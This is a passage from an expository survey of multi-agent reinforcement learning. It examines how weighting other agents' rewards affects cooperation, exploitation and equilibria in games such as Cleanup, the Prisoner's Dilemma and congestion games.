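The race is a plausible explanation for the poor results in Eldorado, but it doesn't explain why plain QMIX, which also learns from the step-by-step sum, did better than selfish Q-learning.

If the reward for finishing is positive, an agent that has completed its task may instead put off finishing to collect the rewards of agents that finish before it. Combining long-run returns removes both incentives, so the designer doesn't have to lower λ to avoid them.

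### Too little information about one's own actions

A shared reward also makes it harder for an agent to learn what its own actions achieved. Suppose six agents' rewards vary independently, and by the same amount, from one attempt to the next. The sum has six times the variance of one agent's reward, so an agent that learns from the sum needs about six times as many attempts to detect the same effect. If the agent instead weights the other five rewards by λ = 0.4, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.4², or 1.8.

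Durugkar and colleagues found that teams learned better when their members kept some weight on private preferences. In their first task, four predators chase one prey on a ten-by-ten grid whose edges wrap around, and catch it by surrounding it on all four sides. The team receives +1 for a catch, −1 if 100 steps pass without one, and 0 otherwise. Each predator also has a preferred way of moving, and the experimenters inferred its private reward from examples of that behaviour. Each predator learned from α times the team's reward plus (1−α) times its private one.

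They then searched for the best four values of α and, after 34 training runs, arrived at around (0.15, 0.09, 0.19, 0.35). With these weights, the predators caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline needed.

In the second task, four agents each choose one of twelve notes at every step, and together they must play a valid chord. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid, and the agents lose reward for repeating or inverting a chord. Each agent also has a private preference for certain sets of chords. The best mix of weights in 29 runs was (0.98, 0.69, 0.95, 0.49), which scored more than three times as high as putting full weight on the team.

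The best score from about 30 trials depends partly on luck, so these scores probably overstate the benefit. But Durugkar and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of preferences in each task, with at least eight runs for each mix of weights, and giving some weight to the agents' own preferences generally worked better than giving none.

A weight of 0.09 on the team would be far too low in a social dilemma. It did no damage in the predator task because three of the four preferred policies could already catch the prey. When an agent already prefers the team's best action, its temptation to abandon that action and its threshold are both zero or negative. A predator's private reward also guided its movements throughout the chase, whereas the team's reward arrived only at the end. A low α therefore gave the agents more guidance without creating much conflict.

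The fourth preference was for random movement, which can't catch the prey. Teams with this preference did worse overall, but an intermediate mix of the preference and the team's reward still beat putting full weight on the team's reward. Perhaps the preference kept the predators trying new moves for longer. Durugkar and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't explain the improvement, since it shows only that private preferences don't necessarily do harm.

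### Too many cleaners

The game Cleanup is a stronger test because its agents' interests conflict. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) trained six agents in Cleanup, divided into three teams of two. Each agent learned from a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's mean reward and the mean reward of all six. Radke and colleagues call the three weights the agent's *credo*, and varied them in steps of 0.2, with eight runs for each combination. The table converts four of the combinations to λ, with separate values for teammates and everyone else.

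| Weight on self, team, all | λ towards teammate | λ towards each other agent | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299.4 |

Agents at λ = 0.4 earned 33 per cent more than agents at λ = 1. In a typical run at full weight, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples, collecting over 700 each. At λ = 0.4, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 each. (Four pickers at that rate would give a mean of 400, so some of the runs behind the average of 305.5 probably did less well.)

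As in Eldorado, the agents with full weight on the group fell short on the reward they were trained to maximize, since all six would have received more if two of the cleaners had started picking. But at λ = 1, a cleaner receives a sixth of a point for every apple, whoever picks it. Two busy pickers already give it a steady reward, which its first clumsy attempts at picking hardly change. At λ = 0.4, an apple that the agent picks itself is worth 2.5 times as much as one that another agent picks, so the benefit of learning to pick shows up more clearly in its reward.

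Weighting only a teammate's reward worked almost as well as putting a moderate weight on everyone's. Agents with a λ of 0.67 towards their teammate and 0 towards the other four earned 299.4 on average. In two of the three teams, one agent cleaned while the other picked, which kept the river clean enough for four pickers. When λ towards the teammate was 0.43, just one team divided the work this way and another agent cleaned only part of the time, so fewer apples grew.

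When each agent puts a weight of 0.8 on the mean reward of all six agents and 0.2 on its own reward, λ is only 0.4. Under full sharing, where the weight on the mean is 1, λ is also 1. Radke and colleagues didn't test any common weight between 0.8 and 1, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range.

The paper also reports high equality in the best-performing groups, but it calculates equality after the agents have shared their rewards, so full sharing is perfectly equal by definition. If equality were measured on the apples each agent picked, 1 minus the Gini index would be about 0.33 if two agents did all the picking equally and 0.67 if four did, so the moderate weight was probably fairer by this measure too.

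Radke and colleagues suggest credit assignment as the cause, and they noticed that the problem grew with the number of agents sharing a reward. They didn't test this explanation directly, but repeating the experiment with COMA, which BAROCCO's actor-critic version uses for its social component, could do so. COMA compares the group's estimated return after an agent's action with the average over the other actions the agent could have taken, holding everyone else's actions fixed. If credit assignment is the problem, COMA should keep too many agents from becoming cleaners at λ = 1.

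Evidence from other games is mixed. In Harvest, Ivanov and colleagues found that agents trained on the plain summed reward collected more apples than those trained with QMIX, COMA or BAROCCO, even though summing rewards doesn't address credit assignment. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Radke and colleagues trained 25 agents on the group's mean reward, and every agent learned to cooperate. Putting full weight on the group may have done no harm in that game because choosing between two actions is much easier than dividing up the work around a river.

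### When concern for others keeps a bad arrangement in place

More altruism can harm even players who know all the payoffs. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which players try to keep their costs low. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In a *congestion game*, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and each resource becomes more costly as more players use it.

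An example from their work, restated in terms of roads, shows how concern for others can make the worst equilibrium worse. Three drivers each have a home route of one main road and one side road. Each can instead take a detour along the other two drivers' main roads and the next driver's side road. The travel time on a main road is 1.5 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, so two drivers take 3 minutes each. On a side road, it is 1 minute multiplied by the number of drivers.

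If all three use their home routes, each trip takes 2.5 minutes and the total is 7.5. If all three take their detours, every main road carries two drivers, so each trip takes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 minutes and the total is 21.

Suppose all three drivers are on detours and one considers returning to the home route. Switching would save that driver half a minute but add a minute in total to the other two trips, a gain-to-harm ratio of 1/2. If the drivers are selfish, the first one switches, the next can then cut a trip from 7 minutes to 4, and the last can cut one from 8 to 2.5, which brings them all to the best outcome. Drivers with λ above 1/2 never make the first switch. This is true even at λ = 1, because the first switch raises the total travel time from 21 minutes to 21.5, although the next two would lower it to 17 and then 7.5.

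Chen and colleagues explain that a change of route can affect many people, and that an altruistic player gives more weight to those effects. More outcomes, both good and bad, are therefore stable when players are altruistic. Apt and Schäfer prove that raising λ never stops an optimum from being an equilibrium. However, it can add bad equilibria.

Too much weight on the group can also keep players in an expensive facility when they share its cost. Suppose ten players split the cost of a warehouse, and each could move alone to one that costs 1. A selfish player stays if the current share is at most 1, so the group can get stuck with a warehouse that costs up to 10. An altruistic player also counts the extra cost that leaving would impose on the others, which raises the limit to 20 at λ = 0.5 and 100 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1 there is no limit, because one player's move always adds the cost of a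 second warehouse to the total.

Other games behave differently. The table covers games in which all players have the same λ and travel time on a road rises linearly with traffic. Its values are the price of anarchy unless otherwise noted.

| Game | Formula | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, individual players | (5+4λ)/(2+λ) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| The same games, best equilibrium (upper bound) | 2/(1+λ) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
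| Congestion, each player picks one road | 4/(3+λ) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Congestion, countless tiny players | 4/(3+2λ−λ²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Sharing costs, 10 players | 10/(1−λ) | 10 | 20 | no limit |

The third row holds only if players don't choose their roads at random. For another class of games, in which players build infrastructure and may duplicate each other's work, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that the bound is 2 at every level of altruism.

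These worst cases don't show how often learners would end up in them. In the road example, if one driver randomly switches back to the home route, both of the others can save time and lower the total by following. Learners that keep exploring might therefore escape, if the first to switch stays there long enough for another to respond. Chen and colleagues also cite a result by Milchtaich that altruism can lower a group's total payoff only at unstable equilibria.

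### The range of usable weights

The weight on the group has to be high enough to prevent the harmful acts and low enough to prevent the unwanted sacrifices. In a one-shot game, the lower limit is the largest ratio of the agent's gain to everyone else's loss among the acts the designer wants to prevent, and the upper limit is the smallest ratio of the agent's loss to everyone else's gain among the sacrifices the designer wants to rule out.

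In the dilemma with the Sacrifice action, mutual cooperation is stable between λ = 1/2 and λ = 10/11. If sacrificing gave the row player 31 points instead of 21, the upper limit would fall to 10/21, below the lower limit, so no weight would make mutual cooperation stable. The sacrifice would also be harder to call a mistake, since it would raise the total from 20 to 31.

For learning agents, the upper limit also depends on the training method. In Eldorado, actor-critic agents did best at λ = 0.5, while Q-learners did well at λ = 1. In Harvest, the total kept rising up to λ = 1, so only a concern for fairness would justify a lower weight there. Designers can often raise the upper limit by combining long-run returns, maximising the minimum, or giving each agent better information about its own contribution. Better training can bring the measured threshold closer to the lower limit, but for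 a given measure of welfare, only changing the game can move that limit.

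## Agents with different weights, and weights that are learned

The thresholds so far are mostly for agents that all have the same λ. When agents have different λs, each compares an act's gain-to-harm ratio with its own λ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 15, 10, 5 and 0, defecting has a ratio of 1/2. If an agent with λ = 0.8 plays one with λ = 0.2, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 15.

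The exploited agent has no incentive to defect, because it learns from its blended reward, which is 0.8 × 15 = 12 when it cooperates with a defector and would be 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 if it defected too. A designer who watched only the blended reward would not notice that the agent earns nothing in the game itself.

A high average weight therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the public goods game with seven players, each has 1 point and the organiser doubles the pot. A player contributes if its λ is above about 0.42. If all seven have λ = 0.45, they all contribute and end up with 2 points each. If four have λ = 1 and three have λ = 0, the average rises to 0.57, but only the four contribute. The contributors end up with 1.14 points each and the other three with 2.14, so the total falls from 14 to 11.

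An agent keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects only if its λ is above the game's fear threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, greed and fear have the same threshold, so any weight high enough for cooperation also leaves an agent open to exploitation. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, where fear is stronger than greed, an agent with λ = 0.5 does best by matching its partner's choice, so a partner cannot exploit it for long.

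### Populations with mixed preferences

McKee and colleagues compared uniform and varied populations in 2020, using the target angles described earlier, which have no equivalent in λ. Each population had 30 agents, and the researchers drew five of them for each episode of Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four each at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. They also trained 80 varied ones, with mean angles from 15 to 75 degrees and standard deviations from about 6 to 11 degrees.

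The table gives the average total reward for some of these populations. The number in brackets is equality, which ranges from 0 (one agent earns everything) to 1 (all earn the same).

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Varied around 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
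| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents collected most of it while the rest did the prosocial work. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return, which was higher in varied populations, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

This is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. The best varied populations in Cleanup had a mean of 75 degrees, and no uniform population had that angle, so 75 degrees may just be a better setting than 90. Varied and uniform populations can be compared directly only at 45 degrees. At that angle, the varied ones earned slightly more in HarvestPatch, by less than half a standard deviation of their own results, and neither kind achieved anything in Cleanup. Among the varied populations, those with a wider spread had a higher median return only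 in HarvestPatch, and mainly at high mean angles.

The experiment also provides little evidence about exploitation. McKee and colleagues studied one successful population per game in detail. In both populations, the agents' angles had a mean of 75 degrees and a standard deviation of 7.5. Agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and more often spared the last apple in a patch. But almost every agent in these populations had an angle above 60 degrees, so the more altruistic agents were working alongside slightly less altruistic ones. A population with a few selfish agents among altruists would be a harder test.

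### Giving weight only to the agents that matter

An agent can also put different weights on different partners. Under reward exchange, each agent divides what it gives away equally among the others, even if some of them have no effect on it. Willis and colleagues instead let each agent choose a separate share for every other agent. Among the arrangements that make cooperation dominant, they look for the one that maximizes the smallest share any agent keeps of its own reward. That maximized share is the game's *general self-interest level*.

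Their example is the ring mentioned earlier, here with three players. Each player either defects, which earns it 1, or cooperates, which gives 3 to the next player. Each player's reward therefore depends only on its own action and that of the player before it. The two schemes compare as follows.

| | Player keeps | Gives to the player before it | Gives to the player after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exchange | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
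| Tailored transfers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Under equal exchange, a defector keeps 3/5 of its extra point. A cooperator gets back 1/5 of the 3 points it provides, which is also 3/5 of a point. With tailored transfers, both amounts are 3/4 of a point. At these limits the players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and if they keep any less of their own reward, cooperating is strictly better.

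The two schemes are equally demanding on the λ scale, because under both each player has a weight of 1/3 on the player that its action affects. Players give away more under equal exchange because each also gives a fifth of its reward to a player whose action doesn't affect it. In a second version of the game, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. Everyone then affects everyone else, so tailoring doesn't help, and the most that all players can keep is still 3/5.

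For a game with a payoff table, Willis and colleagues find the best arrangement with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. A game like Harvest has no such table, so a designer would first have to work out how much each agent affects each of the others.

### Raising the weight on a schedule

The simplest way to change a weight during training is to decide in advance when it will rise. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, had a setting called "team spirit". According to Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, the developers raised this setting, τ, by hand from 0.3 to 1 during training. Each agent's own reward had a weight of 1 − 0.8τ, and each teammate's had a weight of 0.2τ, so

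$$\lambda = \frac{0.2\,\tau}{1-0.8\,\tau}$$

The schedule therefore started at λ = 0.08 and ended at 1. Most of the increase came late, since λ was only 0.44 when τ reached 0.8. A low weight at the start makes it easier for an agent to tell what its own actions achieve, which matters most while it is learning basic skills.

A schedule like this doesn't respond to how the other agents behave. This is safe when one developer trains the whole team, but an agent that reaches λ = 1 will keep cooperating with a selfish agent from outside the team.

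### Adjusting the weight to relative earnings

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *SA-IGA*, propose a rule by which agents adjust their weights as they learn. Each agent weights its own payoff by 1−*w* and the group's mean payoff by *w*. It raises *w* when it expects to earn more than the group average and lowers *w* when it expects to earn less. The theoretical version assumes that each agent knows the payoffs and the other agent's policy. In the practical version, SA-PGA, an agent needs to observe only its own reward and the average reward after each round.

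Zhang and colleagues analyse the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual cooperation is stable if both agents have *w* above 0.8, and mutual defection is stable if both have *w* below 0.4. With two players, λ = *w*/(2−*w*), so these values correspond to λ = 2/3 and λ = 1/4, the game's greed and fear thresholds.

When an SA-PGA agent started with *w* = 1 against a selfish learner in this game, its weight fell and the pair ended in mutual defection. That protects the agent, but the rule can't make two selfish agents care about each other, because they earn the same amount when both defect and so neither weight moves. The SA-PGA agents that learned to cooperate with each other in simulations started at *w* = 0.85, or λ = 0.74, which was already above the threshold.

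Protection against exploitation can also leave agents worse off than the exploitation would. Zhang and colleagues tested a public goods game in which three players can each contribute 2 points to a pot that is doubled and split equally. Three SA-PGA agents learned to contribute. When one player was selfish, the other two, both SA-PGA agents, contributed at first and then stopped. If both had continued, each would have got back 2.67 points for the 2 it put in, a profit of 0.67. They gave up that profit because the selfish player was making 2.67.

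### When the players start from unequal positions

Comparing earnings causes a different problem in asymmetric games. Suppose player A in the original Prisoner's Dilemma receives an extra 20 points whatever happens. Neither player's temptation changes, so mutual cooperation still needs λ = 1/2. But A now earns 30 and B earns 10 when both cooperate. Even if B defects while A cooperates, A still earns more than B, 20 points to 15.

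Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, B is always below the average, so its weight falls to 0 and it defects. A is always above the average, so its weight rises to the maximum and it cooperates. The total is 35 instead of 40, although nobody had exploited B. Zhang and colleagues find the same drift in an asymmetric coordination game, where the better-off player's weight goes to 1 and the worse-off player's goes to 0.

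A direct preference for equal rewards has the same effect. If B has a target angle of 45 degrees in McKee and colleagues' formula, mutual cooperation leaves it 27 degrees from its target. Defecting brings it within 8 degrees, so B reduces its penalty as well as gaining 5 points. Measuring each player's earnings relative to its payoff under mutual defection would remove the problem here, since mutual cooperation raises both payoffs by 5. But a learning agent seldom knows that baseline.

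*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) bases the adjustment on a different comparison. Its LASE agents give part of their reward to others as gifts. To set the size of a gift, an agent estimates how much another agent's action helped it, compared with the actions that agent might have taken instead. A partner whose actions do harm receives less. A head start of 20 points would not affect this estimate, because the head start is the same whichever action the partner takes.

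### Adjusting the weight when results get worse

In D3C, a method from Gemp and colleagues, each agent decides how to divide its own loss (its reward with the sign reversed) among all the agents, including itself, so the total loss stays the same. The method needs no comparison between agents. In one example, an agent learns from 0.9 times its own loss, 0.3 times a second agent's and 0.5 times a third's. This gives it a λ of 1/3 towards the second agent and 5/9 towards the third. An agent doesn't fully control how much it cares about the others, because they choose how much of their losses to hand over.

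Each agent starts with 99 per cent of the weight on its own loss and the rest on the other agents' losses. It then makes a small random change to these weights and keeps it for a number of training steps. If its blended loss rises, the agent moves the weights in the opposite direction; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy, calculated only for the strategies the agents are about to pass through.

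One test of D3C used Coins, a game in which two agents collect coins of two types. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is of its type. The gain-to-harm ratio is therefore at most 1/2. D3C agents came close to the total reward that fully cooperative agents earned, but not steadily. In one run, they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins as their weights shifted towards their own rewards, and then recovered. Such swings occurred under various settings, so an agent that learns its weight may cross the threshold repeatedly.

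In a five-player version of Cleanup, agents trained on the total reward always split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something.

Gemp and colleagues also prove that D3C agents do better than selfish ones in a mixed group, but only for an unusual form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in it decides separately how far to cooperate with every other player, and gains when the others fight among themselves. With five D3C agents and five selfish ones, their formula gives each D3C agent a loss of 8.2, compared with 9 if everyone defects. The same payoffs give each selfish agent a loss of 9.8. The D3C agents cooperate with each other and defect against the selfish players, who are worse off because of that cooperation. In a public goods game, by contrast, cooperators can't exclude anyone from the benefits.

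### Different priorities within one team

Some recent methods learn a different kind of weight. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent weights over several objectives, such as speed and safety, while all agents share a team reward. Its example is two self-driving cars at a junction without traffic lights. If both strongly prefer speed, they may crash, and if both strongly prefer safety, they may both wait. It works better if one prioritizes safety and yields while the other prioritizes getting through.

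Training adjusts these weights using the *team advantage*, the amount by which the team does better than expected. An extra term in the training objective encourages agents to have different priorities. In a test with two agents and two landmarks, each objective rewarded closeness to one landmark. The agents learned to prefer different landmarks and covered both in every evaluation, compared with 80 per cent of evaluations for the best alternative method. Each method had only three training runs.

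Wang and colleagues prove that differences in priorities help the team if each agent gives more weight to the objectives through which it contributes more than the others do. This condition matters because differences in the wrong direction could do harm. Xia and Herrmann (2026) describe a related method in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which adjusts each agent's priorities according to how the resulting policy update affects the team's later performance.

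Neither method addresses selfish partners, since every agent on the team optimizes the team reward. However, the car example resembles a dilemma with stronger greed, where two agents with the same λ can't easily settle which one gives way. Unequal weights would settle it, but the agent with the higher λ would be worse off.

### Would a selfish agent choose to care about others?

Suppose two owners each choose a weight for their own agent and care only about what that agent earns in the game. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's weight alone determines whether it cooperates, so the owners face the same dilemma when they choose weights. Each does best with a selfish agent, whatever the other chooses.

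The answer changes when fear is stronger than greed. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a selfish agent defects and earns 2 whether its partner is selfish or has λ = 0.5, because a partner with λ = 0.5 learns to defect against it. An owner who chooses λ = 0.5 also gets 2 against a selfish agent, but can get 3 against another agent with λ = 0.5 if the pair settles on cooperation. The owner's only loss from choosing the higher weight is the reward the agent misses while it learns what its partner does.

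In the original game, a prosocial weight can still be worth adopting under a binding contract, such as reward exchange. Willis and colleagues do not specify how to enforce such a contract, but they mention legal contracts, self-executing contracts on a blockchain, and a scheme in which agents submit programs that can inspect each other before the game starts.

With more players, a player can do better by staying out of the contract. Suppose three players each have 1 point and the organiser doubles the pot. Two of them can make contributing worthwhile by signing a contract to keep just under 2/3 of their rewards and give the rest to each other. Both end up with 1.33 points instead of 1, but the outsider gets 2.33, more than the 2 it would have if all three contributed. Each player would therefore prefer the other two to sign without it. If the contract takes effect only when all three sign,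 a player that refuses is left with 1 point, so signing becomes the better choice.

### Inferring a weight from behaviour

An observer who knows the gain and the harm from each act can narrow down an agent's weight. If an agent refuses to gain 2 points when doing so would cause 8 points of harm to someone else, its λ is at least 1/4. If it also accepts a gain of 5 that causes 10 points of harm, its λ is at most 1/2. Choices with ratios of gain to harm between 1/4 and 1/2 would narrow the range further.

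This assumes that the agent cares only about immediate payoffs. A selfish agent also cooperates with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, because defecting would reduce its later payoffs, so the observer needs situations in which nobody can retaliate. Even then, an agent may do something helpful because the activity itself is rewarding, which is why Villin and Dimitrakakis observe the same agent in different groups. An agent that adjusts its weight has no single λ to find. With a selfish partner, the SA-PGA agent would appear altruistic at the start of the game and selfish by the end.

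Inferring a weight from the agents' actual rewards is riskier, because those rewards also depend on the other players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at the start of this section, the agent with λ = 0.8 gets nothing while its partner gets 15, so the reward angle is 90 degrees. When the same agent plays a copy of itself, both get 10 and the angle is 45 degrees. McKee and colleagues compared each agent's target angle with the angle formed by the group's actual rewards. They averaged over 100 episodes with randomly drawn groups, which makes the measure less dependent on any one partner. Agents with higher targets tended to experience higher angles, though they behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.
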